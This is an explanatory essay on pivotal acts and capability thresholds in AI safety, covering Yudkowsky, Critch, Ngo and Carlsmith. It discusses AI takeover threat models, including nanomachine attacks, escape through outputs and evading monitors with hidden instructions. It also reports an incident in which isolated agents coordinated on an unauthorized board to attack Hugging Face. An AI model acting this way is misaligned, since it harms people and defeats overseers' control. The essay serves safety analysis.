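# Capability windows, compute limits and whether AI systems could carry out pivotal acts

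## What a pivotal act is and why it was thought necessary

In writing on AI safety, a pivotal act is a single large action that people take with the help of an AI system and that prevents anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. The term comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who expects advanced AI to kill everyone unless its developers first solve very hard problems. He argues that the first group to build a sufficiently capable AI must do more than use it carefully, because other groups will soon have one too. The first group must also use its AI to stop them.

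An AI capable enough to help people perform a pivotal act might also be capable enough to seize control of the world if its aims turned out wrong. Much of the debate therefore concerns how capable a system must be to help with such an act and how capable it must be to overpower people.

### A guarded term

The term goes back to an entry on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles for which Yudkowsky wrote much of the material on AI. According to a later forum post, *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, the entry dates from 2015 and the term spread widely only after MIRI released a set of conversations in 2021. Arbital's *Pivotal act* defines such acts as those that "will make a large positive difference a billion years later" and marks the term as "guarded", meaning that writers should resist the temptation to stretch it.

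The entry does not count as pivotal an AI that can output only machine-checkable proofs of theorems its researchers chose in advance. The proofs might advance mathematics, and mathematics might help with AI safety, but the day after the first proof the world would be in the same danger as before. Curing cancer is excluded for the same reason. The entry does count an AI that copies fifty researchers' brains into software and runs them at ten thousand times normal speed. Those researchers might still fail to make AI safe, but each would get about 190 years of working time for every week that passed outside, and nobody else would have anything comparable.

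Arbital also illustrates the idea with someone dealing from a deck until one of its few aces turns up. The aces stand for superintelligences, with red ones good and black ones fatal. A card that slows the dealer by 1% changes nothing important. A card that raises the share of red aces from 10% to 90% is pivotal, while one that raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% is highly desirable but not pivotal.

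*"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* criticizes people for stretching the term to cover anything that delays advanced AI by some years or decades. A commenter replied that a delay can qualify if somebody has a second plan that needs only that much time. This seems right, and it means the size of a pivotal act depends on what the people carrying it out plan to do afterwards. Other commenters wanted to drop the term altogether. One compared AI to a nuclear power plant, where most of the safety comes from many layers of protection and very little from a single heroic intervention. Someone replied that a rule of thumb about complex systems in general cannot show whether AI is an exception.

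### Why a safe, weak system was not enough

The best-known version of the argument for needing such an act is in points 4 to 6 of *AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022), a long list of dangers. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, or roughly human-level AI, though definitions vary. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) uses a fairly demanding definition, under which an AGI performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. It reserves "superintelligence" for systems far beyond that, perhaps as far ahead of people as people are of frogs.

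In point 4, Yudkowsky argues that the technology will spread, because the chips that AI needs are everywhere and researchers keep improving their methods and publishing them. He estimates that two years after the leading group is able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well, followed by progressively weaker groups with smaller shares of the world's computing power. If all the large developers agreed to hold back, they would delay the deadline, but they would not remove it unless progress in both hardware and software stopped worldwide.

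He does not explain how he arrived at the two years or the five groups. The argument doesn't depend on exact figures, but it does assume that some later group will be careless or unlucky, and that a world with one safe and powerful AI still could not defend itself against someone else's unsafe one. *AGI Ruin* supports the second assumption with a sketch of an attack in which an AI e-mails DNA sequences to a commercial laboratory and persuades a person to mix the proteins that come back. This produces microscopic machines that copy themselves, spread through the atmosphere and kill everyone at the same moment. Vaccines and deterrence would come too late to stop such an attack. A reader who finds the sketch far-fetched has less reason to accept that anyone must stop the other projects, since ordinary defences might be enough.

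Point 5 explains why building only weak systems would not solve the problem. An AI is misaligned if it pursues aims that its developers did not intend and would reject. A misaligned system may still be harmless because it cannot do much, and Yudkowsky calls systems "passively safe" if their weakness makes them safe whatever their aims. He gives a sponge as an example of something very passively safe. But building a sponge does not stop Facebook AI Research, his stand-in for a less careful competitor, from destroying the world six months later.

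In point 6, he argues that somebody has to use an AI to do "some single very large thing" while only one group or a few have AGI. The act requires an AI because if people could do it without one, they could do it today. He thinks any system that powerful is no longer passively safe, and compares it to a nuclear core, which stays safe only as long as its design actively keeps it from melting down. His safety requirement is modest by engineering standards, since he would accept an AGI that performed the act with less than a fifty per cent chance of killing more than a billion people.

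### "Burn all GPUs"

Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is an AI that builds microscopic machines to find and destroy every GPU in the world. GPUs (graphics processing units) are chips that were first designed for video games and now do most of the computing in AI, both to train models and to run them. In training, a program adjusts the billions of numbers that make up a model, over weeks or months, until the model performs well. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP. Running compute is the computing power used to run the finished model, and it determines how long and how fast the model can work on a problem and how many copies can run at once. A company can train a model once and then run one copy or a million. Without GPUs, a rival could neither train a dangerous model nor run one it already had. Proposals for a compute cap would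 use the law to restrict the same chips, by setting an enforced upper limit on training compute, running compute or the size of a computing cluster.

Yudkowsky does not recommend burning GPUs. The machines would have to navigate the complicated open world, which would make the AI behind them needlessly hard to align. He also believes that every known pivotal act lies outside the Overton window, the range of proposals the public will entertain, so he picked one he could disown when people were outraged. He calls it "a mild overestimate" of the power someone would need. It has to be an overestimate because otherwise burning all GPUs would be the easiest pivotal act and he would have to defend it. Because the overestimate is only mild, the example also works as a test. When someone proposes a clever way of making AI safe, he asks how they would use it on a system that could shut down all the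 GPUs in the world. He finds that the system either could not do anything that powerful or would not be easy to align.

*AGI Ruin* does not name the easier act, so readers have to take the word "mild" on trust. There is also some reason to think that the example understates the capability needed. Chip factories would replace the lost GPUs within a few years unless something stopped them too. Governments of nuclear-armed states own some of the chips and would treat whoever burned them as an enemy. A group that wanted the act to last would also have to prevent the chips from being replaced and survive the response.

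### The same power for a different end

This kind of superiority is usually called a decisive strategic advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in *Superintelligence* (2014) as "the level of technological and other advantages sufficient to enable complete world domination", as quoted in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023). The later paper prefers a stricter test, an effective answer to every possible move by one's opponents. The EA Forum's reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that could have dominated the world in the year 1000 might not be enough now. It adds that domination may be harder than destruction because the dominant party may have to withstand later attacks.

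Nuclear weapons are probably the hardest part at present. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that an AI-based military advantage would be decisive only if it undermined a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation. Rendall and colleagues report that some analysts think AI could do this by finding an enemy's submarines and mobile launchers or by building a missile defence without gaps. They also report the political scientist James Fearon's reply that countermeasures could defeat such attempts, and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. If Fearon is right, people or AI systems would need very high capabilities to force a nuclear state to give up AI.

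Writers on military strategy have independently arrived at an idea similar to a pivotal act. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", which holds that the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive strategic advantage and could use it to stop all other AI programmes, by threats or by force. The doctrine assumes that the state keeps control of its AI, but Rendall and colleagues warn that the AI itself could end up at the top of the hierarchy.

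A pivotal act and a takeover, in which an AI system permanently seizes control from humanity, are thus both decisive actions, meaning that the rest of the world can neither stop them nor reverse the result. Finding the world's AI hardware and getting past its owners' defences would help with either. Until late 2021, Yudkowsky's circle used "pivotal" both for an AI that saves the world and for one that ends it. According to Arbital, they changed the usage because they had no clear way to talk specifically about the good outcome.

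A pivotal act and a takeover may require different levels of capability. People would help an AI with a pivotal act but would resist a takeover once they noticed it. A pivotal act may also need to hold only until a better arrangement is ready, whereas a takeover is permanent. Nobody has measured how much these differences affect the capability required. More than ten years after Bostrom's book, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) still lists as open research questions what level of intelligence a decisive strategic advantage requires, whether cyberattacks alone would be enough to gain one, and whether an AI could gain one by persuasion.

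### Critch's objection

Some critics think that planning for a pivotal act is itself a mistake. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (April 2022), the AI researcher Andrew Critch argues against groups planning to shut down all other AGI projects by force. He accepts that AGI could cause human extinction and that, if the world lets other projects run, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI. But he denies that the first group should therefore build weapons against the others' hardware. He argues that a company will probably have other surprising capabilities before it has AGI, and that it can show these to influential outsiders who doubted them and can then help to bring in regulation.

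Most of Critch's post is about how the intention affects people before anyone acts on it. A company that plans to sabotage its competitors has to hire staff who accept the plan. They will distrust their neighbours and, as the team grows, one another. If they obtain a powerful technology, they will feel pressure to use it quickly, before someone stops them. The other companies hear of the plan from departing employees, fear for their property and physical safety, and race harder. Critch does think humanity should have the hardware-destroying capability for emergencies, such as an AGI that has leaked onto the internet, but he thinks AGI companies should not be the ones planning to build it.

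*"Pivotal Act" Intentions* describes the drawbacks of planning a unilateral act but says little about the chances of convincing global institutions instead. A commenter on the post argued that people who favour a unilateral act are not committing a fallacy but are far more pessimistic about those chances. Other critics pointed to gain-of-function research, in which biologists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Despite alarming demonstrations and many ideas for regulation, the world still had not banned it by 2022.

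Critch's June 2022 follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, proposed that many states and companies might bring about the same result piece by piece. His example was an "AI immune system" made up of a much more secure internet and a network of devices that would use an electromagnetic pulse to disable any equipment that appeared to be running a rogue AI. Yudkowsky replied in a comment that this sounded less frightening than burning GPUs only because it was vaguer. He asked who would run the devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. He also asked whether "more secure" meant that superhuman AIs had rewritten the world's software.

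Critch's objection concerns who should act and how a plan affects everyone else in the meantime, not whether a pivotal act is feasible. Whether an AI of a given strength could help shut down dangerous projects everywhere, and whether it could take over instead, doesn't depend on anyone's intentions. Anyone pursuing his alternative would need to know this too, because somebody has to build the immune system and keep a clever AI from disabling it. A government that rejects pivotal acts would still need to know when a developer's AI becomes a threat to it. And if any AI strong enough for the act were also strong enough to take over, an AI company would have one more reason to give up the plan.

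The AI researcher Richard Ngo had discussed the question of strength with Yudkowsky in September 2021, in the first of the written conversations that MIRI published that year. Ngo suggested that there might be a wide range between human-level intelligence and the level at which an AI would decide to take over the world, and that AIs in that range could help solve alignment. Yudkowsky said that solving alignment would require an AI to work in a more dangerous domain than designing microscopic machines would.

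## The range between human-level and decisive capability

The capability window is the range between an AI that can do what people do and one that can act decisively, meaning that the rest of the world could no longer stop it. Ngo's suggestion depends on this window existing. An AI inside it might design drugs or find software faults better than any person, but people could still stop it or undo what it had done.

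Such a range plausibly exists. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, describe machine intelligence as a continuum and call a system superintelligent when it is more capable than large organizations of people. A system that matched a large company would be far more capable than any individual, yet no large company today can conquer the world or stop everyone else from building AI. The comparison is imperfect, since a company works at human speed, cannot copy its best engineer and depends on employees who might refuse to join a coup. But it suggests that an AI would have to be much more capable than one clever person before it could act decisively.

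### Two thresholds

The pivotal threshold is the least capability an AI system needs to carry out a pivotal act with human help. The takeover threshold is the least capability a misaligned AI system needs to take over. If the pivotal threshold is lower, there is a usable window between the two, where a system is strong enough for the act but too weak to take over, whatever its aims. Otherwise, there is no usable window. Any AI that could help with the act could also take over, so people would have to get its aims right before using it.

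Suppose capability could be measured on a single scale where a good human expert scores 100. If the pivotal threshold is 140 and the takeover threshold is 160, the capability window runs from 100 to 140 and the usable window from 140 to 160. If the two thresholds are swapped, the capability window still runs from 100 to 140, because it ends at whichever threshold comes first, but there is no usable window. So people could spend many years with AI somewhat more capable than they are and still not know whether a system strong enough for a pivotal act would be too weak to take over.

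A usable window also has to be wide enough that developers can reach it despite errors in their estimates. A developer who aims for 150 with estimates that could be off by 15 points might build a system that scores 165 and find out too late.

The takeover threshold concerns what a system could do, whatever it wants, so a system above it may not want to take over. In 2021 Ngo asked how far above human level a system trained only to answer questions could go before it decided to take over, which is partly a question about its aims. A system below the threshold may still be able to kill a great many people, so being in the usable window is a weaker kind of safety than that of Yudkowsky's sponge, which cannot do great harm at all.

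The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety* (2025) describes a similar range, the "sweet spot", in which AI systems can radically improve the world's means of keeping AI safe but cannot yet disempower humanity, given the countermeasures in place. The range ends roughly at the takeover threshold and probably starts below the pivotal threshold, because an AI could greatly speed up safety research without stopping anyone's project. Someone who expects many such improvements to add up can therefore believe that a sweet spot exists without believing that a usable window does.

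### The thresholds depend on the world

Carlsmith has good reason to mention countermeasures, because both thresholds depend on the world the AI system is in as well as on the system itself. The same AI might take over a world with poor computer security and fail in a world with good security.

Nuclear weapons show how much a capability's effect depends on its surroundings. Two guests interviewed by Luisa Rodriguez about AI and nuclear deterrence thought that AI may make an attacker more capable, but that near-certainty of success will remain extremely hard to reach. Some command bunkers are 700 metres underground, where better targeting does not help the attacker, although the digital networks that connect leaders to their weapons are more exposed. The guests also thought that even a 95 per cent effective first strike would leave the stakes unchanged, because a few surviving warheads could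 still destroy several cities.

Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* also doubts that genius alone wins wars. It sees a larger possible role for speed, and for the "wonder-weapons" that people imagine an AGI providing, such as a cyberattack that disarms the enemy completely. Whether such weapons would work depends partly on how well the other side has prepared. Rodriguez's guests accept that a very fast advance in AI could leave rivals too little time to adapt. If so, a system that appears suddenly could act decisively at a lower level of capability than one that arrives after several years of slightly weaker systems.

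These obstacles can affect the two thresholds differently. A nuclear-armed state that refuses to give up AI could obstruct both a pivotal act and a takeover. But the people planning a pivotal act would have to consider retaliation against their own cities, while a misaligned AI might care only about its own hardware. Nuclear deterrence may therefore raise the pivotal threshold more than the takeover threshold, which would shrink any window in which an AI could carry out a pivotal act but not a takeover.

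Rival AI projects have a similar effect, because the act has to stop each one. Their effect on the takeover threshold is harder to predict, because well-run rivals could lend their AIs to the defence, while badly run ones could give a misaligned system somewhere to escape to. Monitoring is more helpful, because if a company checks its AI's work closely and can shut it down quickly, the AI needs more skill to take over and the company loses only some speed on its task. In the example above, good monitoring might raise the takeover threshold from 160 to 175. If ten more countries then put data centres in bunkers, the pivotal threshold might rise from 140 to 180, and the usable window would be gone.

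Comparisons between the capability needed for a pivotal act and the capability needed for a takeover most easily go wrong when they assume different access to tools. An AI confined to a sealed computer would need extraordinary ability to take over, while an AI with a laboratory, a budget and a government's backing would need much less to perform a pivotal act. But the second AI could also use those resources for a takeover, so the threshold for the act should be compared with the takeover threshold for an AI that has the same resources.

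Both thresholds also move over time. As automated laboratories and robots spread, an AI could become able to take over without improving. Falling computing costs raise the pivotal threshold. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload will fall at least fourfold each year. At that rate, a workload that costs a billion dollars today will cost about a quarter of a million in six years and under a thousand in ten. A pivotal act that has to stop three companies this year might have to stop thousands of small groups a decade later.

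### The argument from the window

The capability window gives rise to a simple argument, which runs as follows:

- There is a range of capability between human level and the level that decisive action requires.
- AI systems will stay in that range for some time.
- A system in that range cannot act decisively.
- So while AI systems are in that range, they can carry out neither a takeover nor a pivotal act.

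Optimists tend to remember the half about takeovers and pessimists the half about pivotal acts, but the same premises support both.

People who doubt that AI could ever give anyone a decisive strategic advantage would reject the first premise, because in their view the range has no upper end. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* treats the claim that an AI technology could give one of today's superpowers such an advantage as a premise that needs its own analysis. If the claim is false, AI could not enable a takeover by force or a forcible pivotal act.

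Yudkowsky mostly doubts that systems will stay in the range for long. In 2021 he described scenarios in which AGI comes from a breakthrough that is already scaling up fast. By the time anyone could use the technology to drive cars, it would be able to end the world if its developers gave it more computing power, or soon would be. The range would still exist, but nobody would have time to do much in it. *Intermediate Superintelligence*, an essay from the time of GPT-4, instead predicts years, if not decades, in which people can practise managing AIs that are in some ways smarter than they are.

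Ngo's position challenges the third premise, which is ambiguous. If it means that a system in the range cannot act decisively by itself, it is plausible but doesn't rule out a pivotal act, because people might supply what the AI lacks. If it means that the system cannot act decisively even with people's help, it does rule out a pivotal act, but it is true by definition, since the range ends where decisive action becomes possible. To show that a particular system is too weak, someone would then have to find out where the range ends, and Ngo thought that AIs could make a breakthrough in alignment research well before they were dangerous.

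Yudkowsky said in 2021 that, apart from building a friendly AI, he could not think of anything a mind just barely smarter than a human could do that would change the situation. He thought a large enough act would require noticeably better than human ability at nanoengineering, and said this was why he was not gathering the smartest people alive to do it themselves. His reasoning has some force, because if an AI slightly better than the best engineers were enough, a team of the best engineers should come close, and no such team has a plan that looks remotely adequate.

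But an AI slightly better than the best engineer would also have other advantages. *Intermediate Superintelligence* points out that AIs don't tire, that they can share memories directly, and that a team of them can copy whichever member has the expertise it needs. It estimates that these advantages might make AIs several times more productive than equally intelligent people. It expects diminishing returns from putting a million copies of an Einstein on a single project, because they would spend much of their time on routine work or waiting for experiments. Being several times more productive is far from being decisive, but comparing the AI to one slightly cleverer person probably puts the top of the range too high.

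Carlsmith can accept the whole argument and remain fairly hopeful, because his hope does not depend on one decisive act. If AIs in the range improve computer security, safety testing and alignment research, they can raise the takeover threshold before anyone reaches it. But he warns that the same kind of AI labour will probably speed up the development of more capable AI enormously. He thinks disaster is likely if safety work cannot benefit comparably, the problem is fairly hard and developers do not hold back.

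### Systems with uneven abilities

No real system has a single level of ability, although the thresholds so far have been points on a single scale. *Intermediate Superintelligence* compares three tasks. Computers are astronomically better than people at multiplying large numbers. Their advantage at chess is smaller, and they mostly choose the same openings that people have played for decades. When the essay appeared, they were still far worse than a competent person at writing large programs or novels. The essay suggests that the machine's advantage may shrink as tasks become more open-ended, perhaps because the number of possibilities grows so quickly that people are already near the practical limit.

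The software part of this comparison is out of date. Genewein and colleagues list AI systems that translated a 500,000-line codebase from one programming language to another in under two weeks. They also list AI systems that found nearly a thousand faults in the Linux kernel that let an ordinary user gain greater control of a machine, checked the faults and drafted repairs. Another entry is a single batch of hundreds of AI-produced mathematical manuscripts, many with proofs that a computer can check. These runs were expensive, and some of the other results on the list are only candidate proofs. Even so, a limit that a few years ago seemed as if it might be fundamental has moved a long way.

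When systems have uneven abilities, a capability threshold has to specify a level for each skill. Suppose only two skills matter, engineering and manipulating people. A pivotal act might require a score of 150 in engineering and very little manipulation, because willing people would handle the politics. A takeover might require 130 in engineering and 140 in manipulation. A system that scored 155 in engineering and 90 in manipulation could then help with the act but could not take over, while the reverse would be true of a system that scored 135 and 145. The second system has the higher average, 140 against 122.5, so anyone who ranked the two by average score would choose the wrong one for the act.

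In this version, the usable window is a set of combinations of abilities rather than a range on a single scale. It can exist even if a system equally capable at everything would be able to take over before it could carry out a pivotal act. Developers would need to train the skills that the act requires and leave out those that a takeover requires. Ngo said in 2021 that less general AIs might achieve a lot because people can fill in the gaps. A misaligned AI would have to fill its own gaps or find people willing or foolish enough to fill them.

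How reassuring this is depends on how far the skills can be separated. Yudkowsky considered whether an AI could be good at designing microscopic machines without being superhuman at understanding and manipulating people, and answered roughly "Perhaps, but not by default". He thought the skills had too much in common for ordinary training to produce one without the other. An extreme skill might also make up for a weakness. An AI that is a poor liar but very good at stealing money could hire people who lie well. So it would be unwise to rely on a system's weakest skill to prevent a takeover, even though a takeover probably needs a broader set of skills than an act that people support.

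### How long the range might last

In the 2021 discussion, Yudkowsky said he mostly expected the phase of roughly human-level AI to last less than five years before someone could destroy the world by turning the system up. He offered the figure loosely and said that reality might surprise him. In the same conversation, he gave a separate best-case estimate of three months to two years for how long only a few groups would have AGI that they could scale to dangerous levels.

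He gave several reasons for expecting a short phase. People cannot enlarge their brains or wire them together, whereas a developer can run an AI on more chips. He expected some sudden jumps in AI progress, like the one humans made with language and culture. He also thought it would be odd if AIs that could hold a human-like conversation and run their own companies remained bad at science for long.

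Ngo replied that people would do whatever AIs could not yet do, which should smooth out the jumps. He also said that it was hard, at the time, to improve neural networks by giving them more computing power at run time. This second point is now much weaker, because developers routinely let models reason at length before they answer.

Games give some idea of how long machines take to cross the human range. A chess program first won a tournament game against a person in 1967, and a computer did not beat the world champion in a match until 1997. Go programs spent decades at amateur level, but AlphaGo went from beating a European professional in 2015 to beating the world's top-ranked player in 2017, in less than two years. Yudkowsky had come to think the range between an ordinary person and a genius was a little wider than he once believed, since AlphaGo took a couple of years to cross even the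 upper part of it. But he noted that Go took less time than chess, and he thought the crossings were getting faster. Both games have fixed rules and a clear winner, and a program can play itself millions of times, so they are probably a poor guide to how long AI will take to become better than people at running a laboratory or a war.

*Intermediate Superintelligence* explains why an AI could go from hopeless to very good at a task within a single generation of models. A complex job consists of many smaller jobs. If a weak worker's plan has twice as many steps and each step takes twice as long, the job takes four times as long, and more layers of planning widen the gap. A modest gain in ability can therefore have a large effect. But harder tasks come within reach later, so AI can take a long time to cross the whole range even if it crosses it quickly on each task. The essay also notes that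 projects are often limited by things other than cleverness. AI research, for example, needs large amounts of computing for experiments, and even a smarter researcher has to wait for the results.

Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year the computing power a dollar buys grows about 1.5-fold, spending on AI hardware grows about 2.5-fold, and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result about threefold. Multiplied together, these increase effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms, about 11-fold a year. The researchers round this down to tenfold and stress that the true rate could be much larger or smaller.

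If AI needed a thousand times more effective compute to cross the capability window, the crossing would take three years at that pace, or about four and a half if spending stopped growing and the other two trends continued. Yudkowsky's five years would correspond to a factor of 100,000 with all three trends continuing. Nobody knows the real factor, and there may not be one. Yudkowsky suspected in 2021 that larger versions of the models of the day would not be enough for AGI. If he was right, the timing depends on when somebody finds a better method. Genewein and colleagues also leave open whether a tenfold increase in effective compute brings a fixed gain in ability or a proportional one.

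The largest uncertainty is how much AI will speed up its own development. Genewein and colleagues distinguish exponential growth, in which every doubling takes the same time, from hyperbolic growth, in which doublings get faster as the quantity grows. In the simplest hyperbolic case, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so if the first took a year, all the others together would take only one more. Shortages and delays eventually slow any real process, and the curve flattens into an S. But if they set in late, AI could cross a very wide range of capability in a few months. The automation of AI research has only just begun, and Genewein and colleagues consider it unknown at what point it will meet such limits.

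For the feedback to sustain itself, each improvement in AI has to speed up research by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding the next one. The share of a developer's research that AI does can't show whether this is happening, because it doesn't measure the rate of progress. If AI led a quarter of a company's projects and they all waited in the same queue for chips, the company might not move much faster.

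### What the measurements of 2026 leave open

Broader measures show AI improving quickly, but nobody knows what score on any of them would be enough for a pivotal act or a takeover. Epoch AI, a research organization, combines results from many benchmarks into a single Capabilities Index. In its tables, the best score rose from 125.8 with GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025. A single score also hides the unevenness between abilities that might make a usable window possible.

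METR, an organization that tests AI systems, measures a model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) put this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, though METR later corrected its method, which lowered recent models' values by up to 20 per cent. In May 2026 METR listed an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at sixteen hours or more, and it regards measurements above sixteen hours as unreliable with its present tasks.

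Later estimates of the doubling time are around four months. At that rate, the horizon would grow from sixteen hours to a working year of 2,000 hours in a little over two years. Even that would not amount to decisive capability, because METR's tasks are mostly technical work with a clear standard of success, and nobody is trying to stop the model from finishing them. A pivotal act or a takeover would involve opponents who notice what is happening and respond.

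A success rate of one half is also far below what most decisive actions need. If a plan has a hundred steps and each succeeds 99 per cent of the time, the whole plan works only about 37 per cent of the time. People considering a pivotal act against nuclear-armed states would presumably reject those odds. A misaligned AI that expected its developers to replace it next month might accept them and attempt a takeover at a capability level its developers thought too low to justify the risk.

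## Could a system too weak to be dangerous perform a pivotal act?

Yudkowsky's answer is no. In point 7 of *AGI Ruin*, he considers a "pivotal weak act", which an AI could help with while still being weak enough to be passively safe. The act would have to stop any other AGI from destroying the world a year later, and it would have to be something people cannot simply do today. He says nothing like that exists, and his reasoning runs roughly as follows:

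1. People cannot carry out a pivotal act now, because the other AI developers don't want to be stopped and are about as capable as anyone trying to stop them.
2. So the act needs an AI with abilities that people lack and are not close to having.
3. An AI with abilities that strong is not passively safe.
4. So no passively safe AI can perform a pivotal act.

In his 2021 discussion with Ngo, Yudkowsky set the bar at an AI "noticeably better than a human at nanoengineering", well beyond step 2's minimum. His example of something too weak is deploying GPT-4 on Twitter to give scientifically literate arguments about everything. Even if that improved public debate, it would not stop a careless company from destroying the world six months later, or an open-source group from doing so a year later.

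The conclusion does not rule out a usable window, because a system in that window need not be passively safe. To rule it out, Yudkowsky would have to show that any AI strong enough to perform a pivotal act could also take over.

### Obstacles other than a lack of insight

People may be unable to do something for reasons that have little to do with intelligence. In 2021 Ngo asked about an AI that only writes plans for people to carry out. Yudkowsky replied that he could easily build a program that safely printed a very high-level plan telling Ngo to go and save the world. He asked what made a useful plan so hard to find that nobody had already found it. He argued that an easily found plan would not be enough, and that an AI that found a hard one must have worked through a great many complicated facts about the world and would be very dangerous if its aims were not exactly what people hoped.

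But some plans are easy to think of and hard to carry out. Inspecting every large data centre in the world every day requires no new idea, but it would take an enormous number of skilled inspectors and owners willing to let them in. Similarly, American and Soviet engineers knew how to dismantle their missiles years before the two countries agreed, in 1987, to destroy a whole class of them and admit each other's inspectors.

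An AI no cleverer than a good engineer could help with such obstacles. It could make inspection cheap, or fix software vulnerabilities faster than attackers find them. It might even help rivals trust each other, because it could examine one side's secret code, report only whether the code breaks an agreement, and then be erased. A human inspector would remember the code. Both sides would first have to make sure nobody had tampered with the AI, which is itself difficult.

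Many fast copies of a human-level system might also do what no group of people can. Arbital's fifty researchers copied into software are no cleverer than the originals, but Arbital counts them as pivotal because they run so fast. This weakens step 2, since enough speed can make up for a lack of extra insight. But it doesn't show that a system too weak to be dangerous could perform a pivotal act, because fifty misaligned minds running at that speed would be dangerous.

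In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were meant to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board nobody had authorized. About 700 of them joined the attack. The copies could evidently organize themselves on a large scale for a purpose their developers had not chosen.

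Rivals can buy copies of AI systems too, so if a pivotal act depends on the quantity of work done, the leading group has to finish it while it still has much more AI labour than everyone else. Yudkowsky expected that lead to be short.

### From powerful to dangerous

Some AIs already do things that people cannot, yet are not dangerous. AlphaFold 2 predicts the shapes of proteins far better than any biologist and could not take over anything. Yudkowsky accepts this. In 2021 he imagined aliens who would hand over an aligned superintelligence in return for a computer-checkable proof of the ABC conjecture, a hard problem in number theory. He thought people might then be able to save the world with a fairly shallow system that had memorized a huge number of patterns in proofs. He was not sure it would work, but nothing in his understanding of intelligence ruled it out. He knew of no real pivotal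 act that needed only mathematics, but said he would switch to one at once if anyone found it.

The case against weak pivotal acts rests more on a survey of the acts people have thought of than on a general truth about powerful AI. Yudkowsky thinks people have searched long enough that their failure to find a weak pivotal act is informative. But the searchers were a small group, and most were better at computer science than at diplomacy or military planning.

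*AGI Ruin* also lists ways an AI might be dangerous, which helps in judging a particular act. An AI might be able to build microscopic machines and have permission to do so, or it might get onto the internet without permission and pay somebody to build them. It might hack enough computers to create a smarter successor, or understand people so well that it could treat them as machinery. Each of these requires particular abilities and some access to the world. Anyone who claims that an act requires a dangerous AI should be able to say which of these things, or what other dangerous thing, the AI could do.

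Yudkowsky would add that an AI much smarter than people could probably escape just by producing output that they read. That may be true of an AI that is smarter in every respect, but it is much less obvious for one that is far better than people at reading satellite images and ordinary at everything else.

### Nanotechnology

To burn all GPUs with microscopic machines, an AI would have to design the machines, predict how they would behave outside a laboratory and get someone to build the first ones. The machines would have to copy themselves, spread, and distinguish GPUs from other chips, such as those in pacemakers.

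Ngo asked how designing protein factories that build tiny factories that build tiny machines differed from predicting the shapes of proteins. Yudkowsky replied that if it posed no new kind of problem, people could perhaps do it with AlphaFold 3, which would be as safe as AlphaFold 2, but he did not believe this. AlphaFold 3 came out in 2024 and predicts how proteins fit together with DNA and other molecules, but nobody has used it to build such a factory. Yudkowsky expected this, although it doesn't show that a narrow program could never do the job.

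*AGI Ruin* gives a reason to expect that a narrow program could not perform a pivotal act. AlphaZero mastered Go by playing itself many times, which was easy to do. Making a million failed attempts to build nanotechnology is impractical, so the AI must learn on other problems and apply what it has learned to one it has never practised. An AI that can do that is probably good at many other things. A fast and accurate simulation of molecules would weaken this argument, because the AI could then practise on the problem itself. It still could not learn to burn all GPUs through repeated failures, because people would notice the first attempt.

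Asking for a smaller achievement would not help much either. Yudkowsky pointed out that asking people in the 16th century for one mRNA vaccine would not be very different from asking for millions, because almost all the difficulty is in being able to make one. He also thought that an AI that designed such machines would be lethal if it spent even one per cent of its time considering how to kill its operators.

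The argument that an AI powerful enough for this act could also take over is convincing, because machines that can find and destroy every GPU could be redesigned to find and destroy every person. The act might also fail because the designs need years of experiments or because some of the chips are in sealed bunkers. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that before any AI can overpower humanity with nanotechnology, less capable AIs will already have killed people in more boring ways or greatly advanced human research. If he is right, nobody will face the choice in the example.

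### Monitoring every project

Ngo proposed two acts that need much less engineering. One was to monitor all potential AGI projects so closely that the United States and China could work on a joint project without either worrying that the other was secretly racing ahead.

An AI could help to find hidden data centres using satellite images, electricity use and chip sales. Inside a known data centre, it could check whether the computers were training a forbidden model and notice attempts to disguise the work. It would need to be extremely good at analysis and at spotting deception, but it would not need to design weapons or persuade anyone. On abilities alone, this kind of monitoring is probably the best candidate for a pivotal act that an AI could help with while being too weak to take over.

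Yudkowsky replied that countries in history books do not behave this way. At the level of monitoring they would actually accept, he thought, the scheme would not work well enough to prevent the end of the world once the know-how spread. He also said that the AI wasn't doing much of the work, and asked why people did not do it now if it was possible. (He added a request that nobody actually try, because it would backfire badly.)

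The question of why people don't do it now has a reasonable answer, since cheaper inspection and better protection of secrets could change what governments will accept. His doubts about politics are harder to answer. Monitoring can show that a country is cheating but can't make it stop, and a country that fears being caught can refuse to join. Governments would first have to agree on the scheme and the punishments, and that agreement would already have done much of what the AI was supposed to do.

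Monitoring could also fail if better methods eventually let someone train a dangerous model on a few machines in an ordinary building, where satellites would not find it. Another risk is the monitoring AI itself. Its analytical skill might be harmless in a sealed computer but dangerous when it has access to every project on Earth. The scheme's designers would need to limit that access as much as possible and ensure that the AI's reports could not carry hidden instructions to the computers it inspected.

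Ngo did not press the point. He said he was quite uncertain about the geopolitics, and that his strength, and probably Yudkowsky's, was thinking about cognition. They moved on, so most of the 2021 discussion is about how minds work, with very little about the disagreement this candidate depends on.

### Sabotage of rival projects

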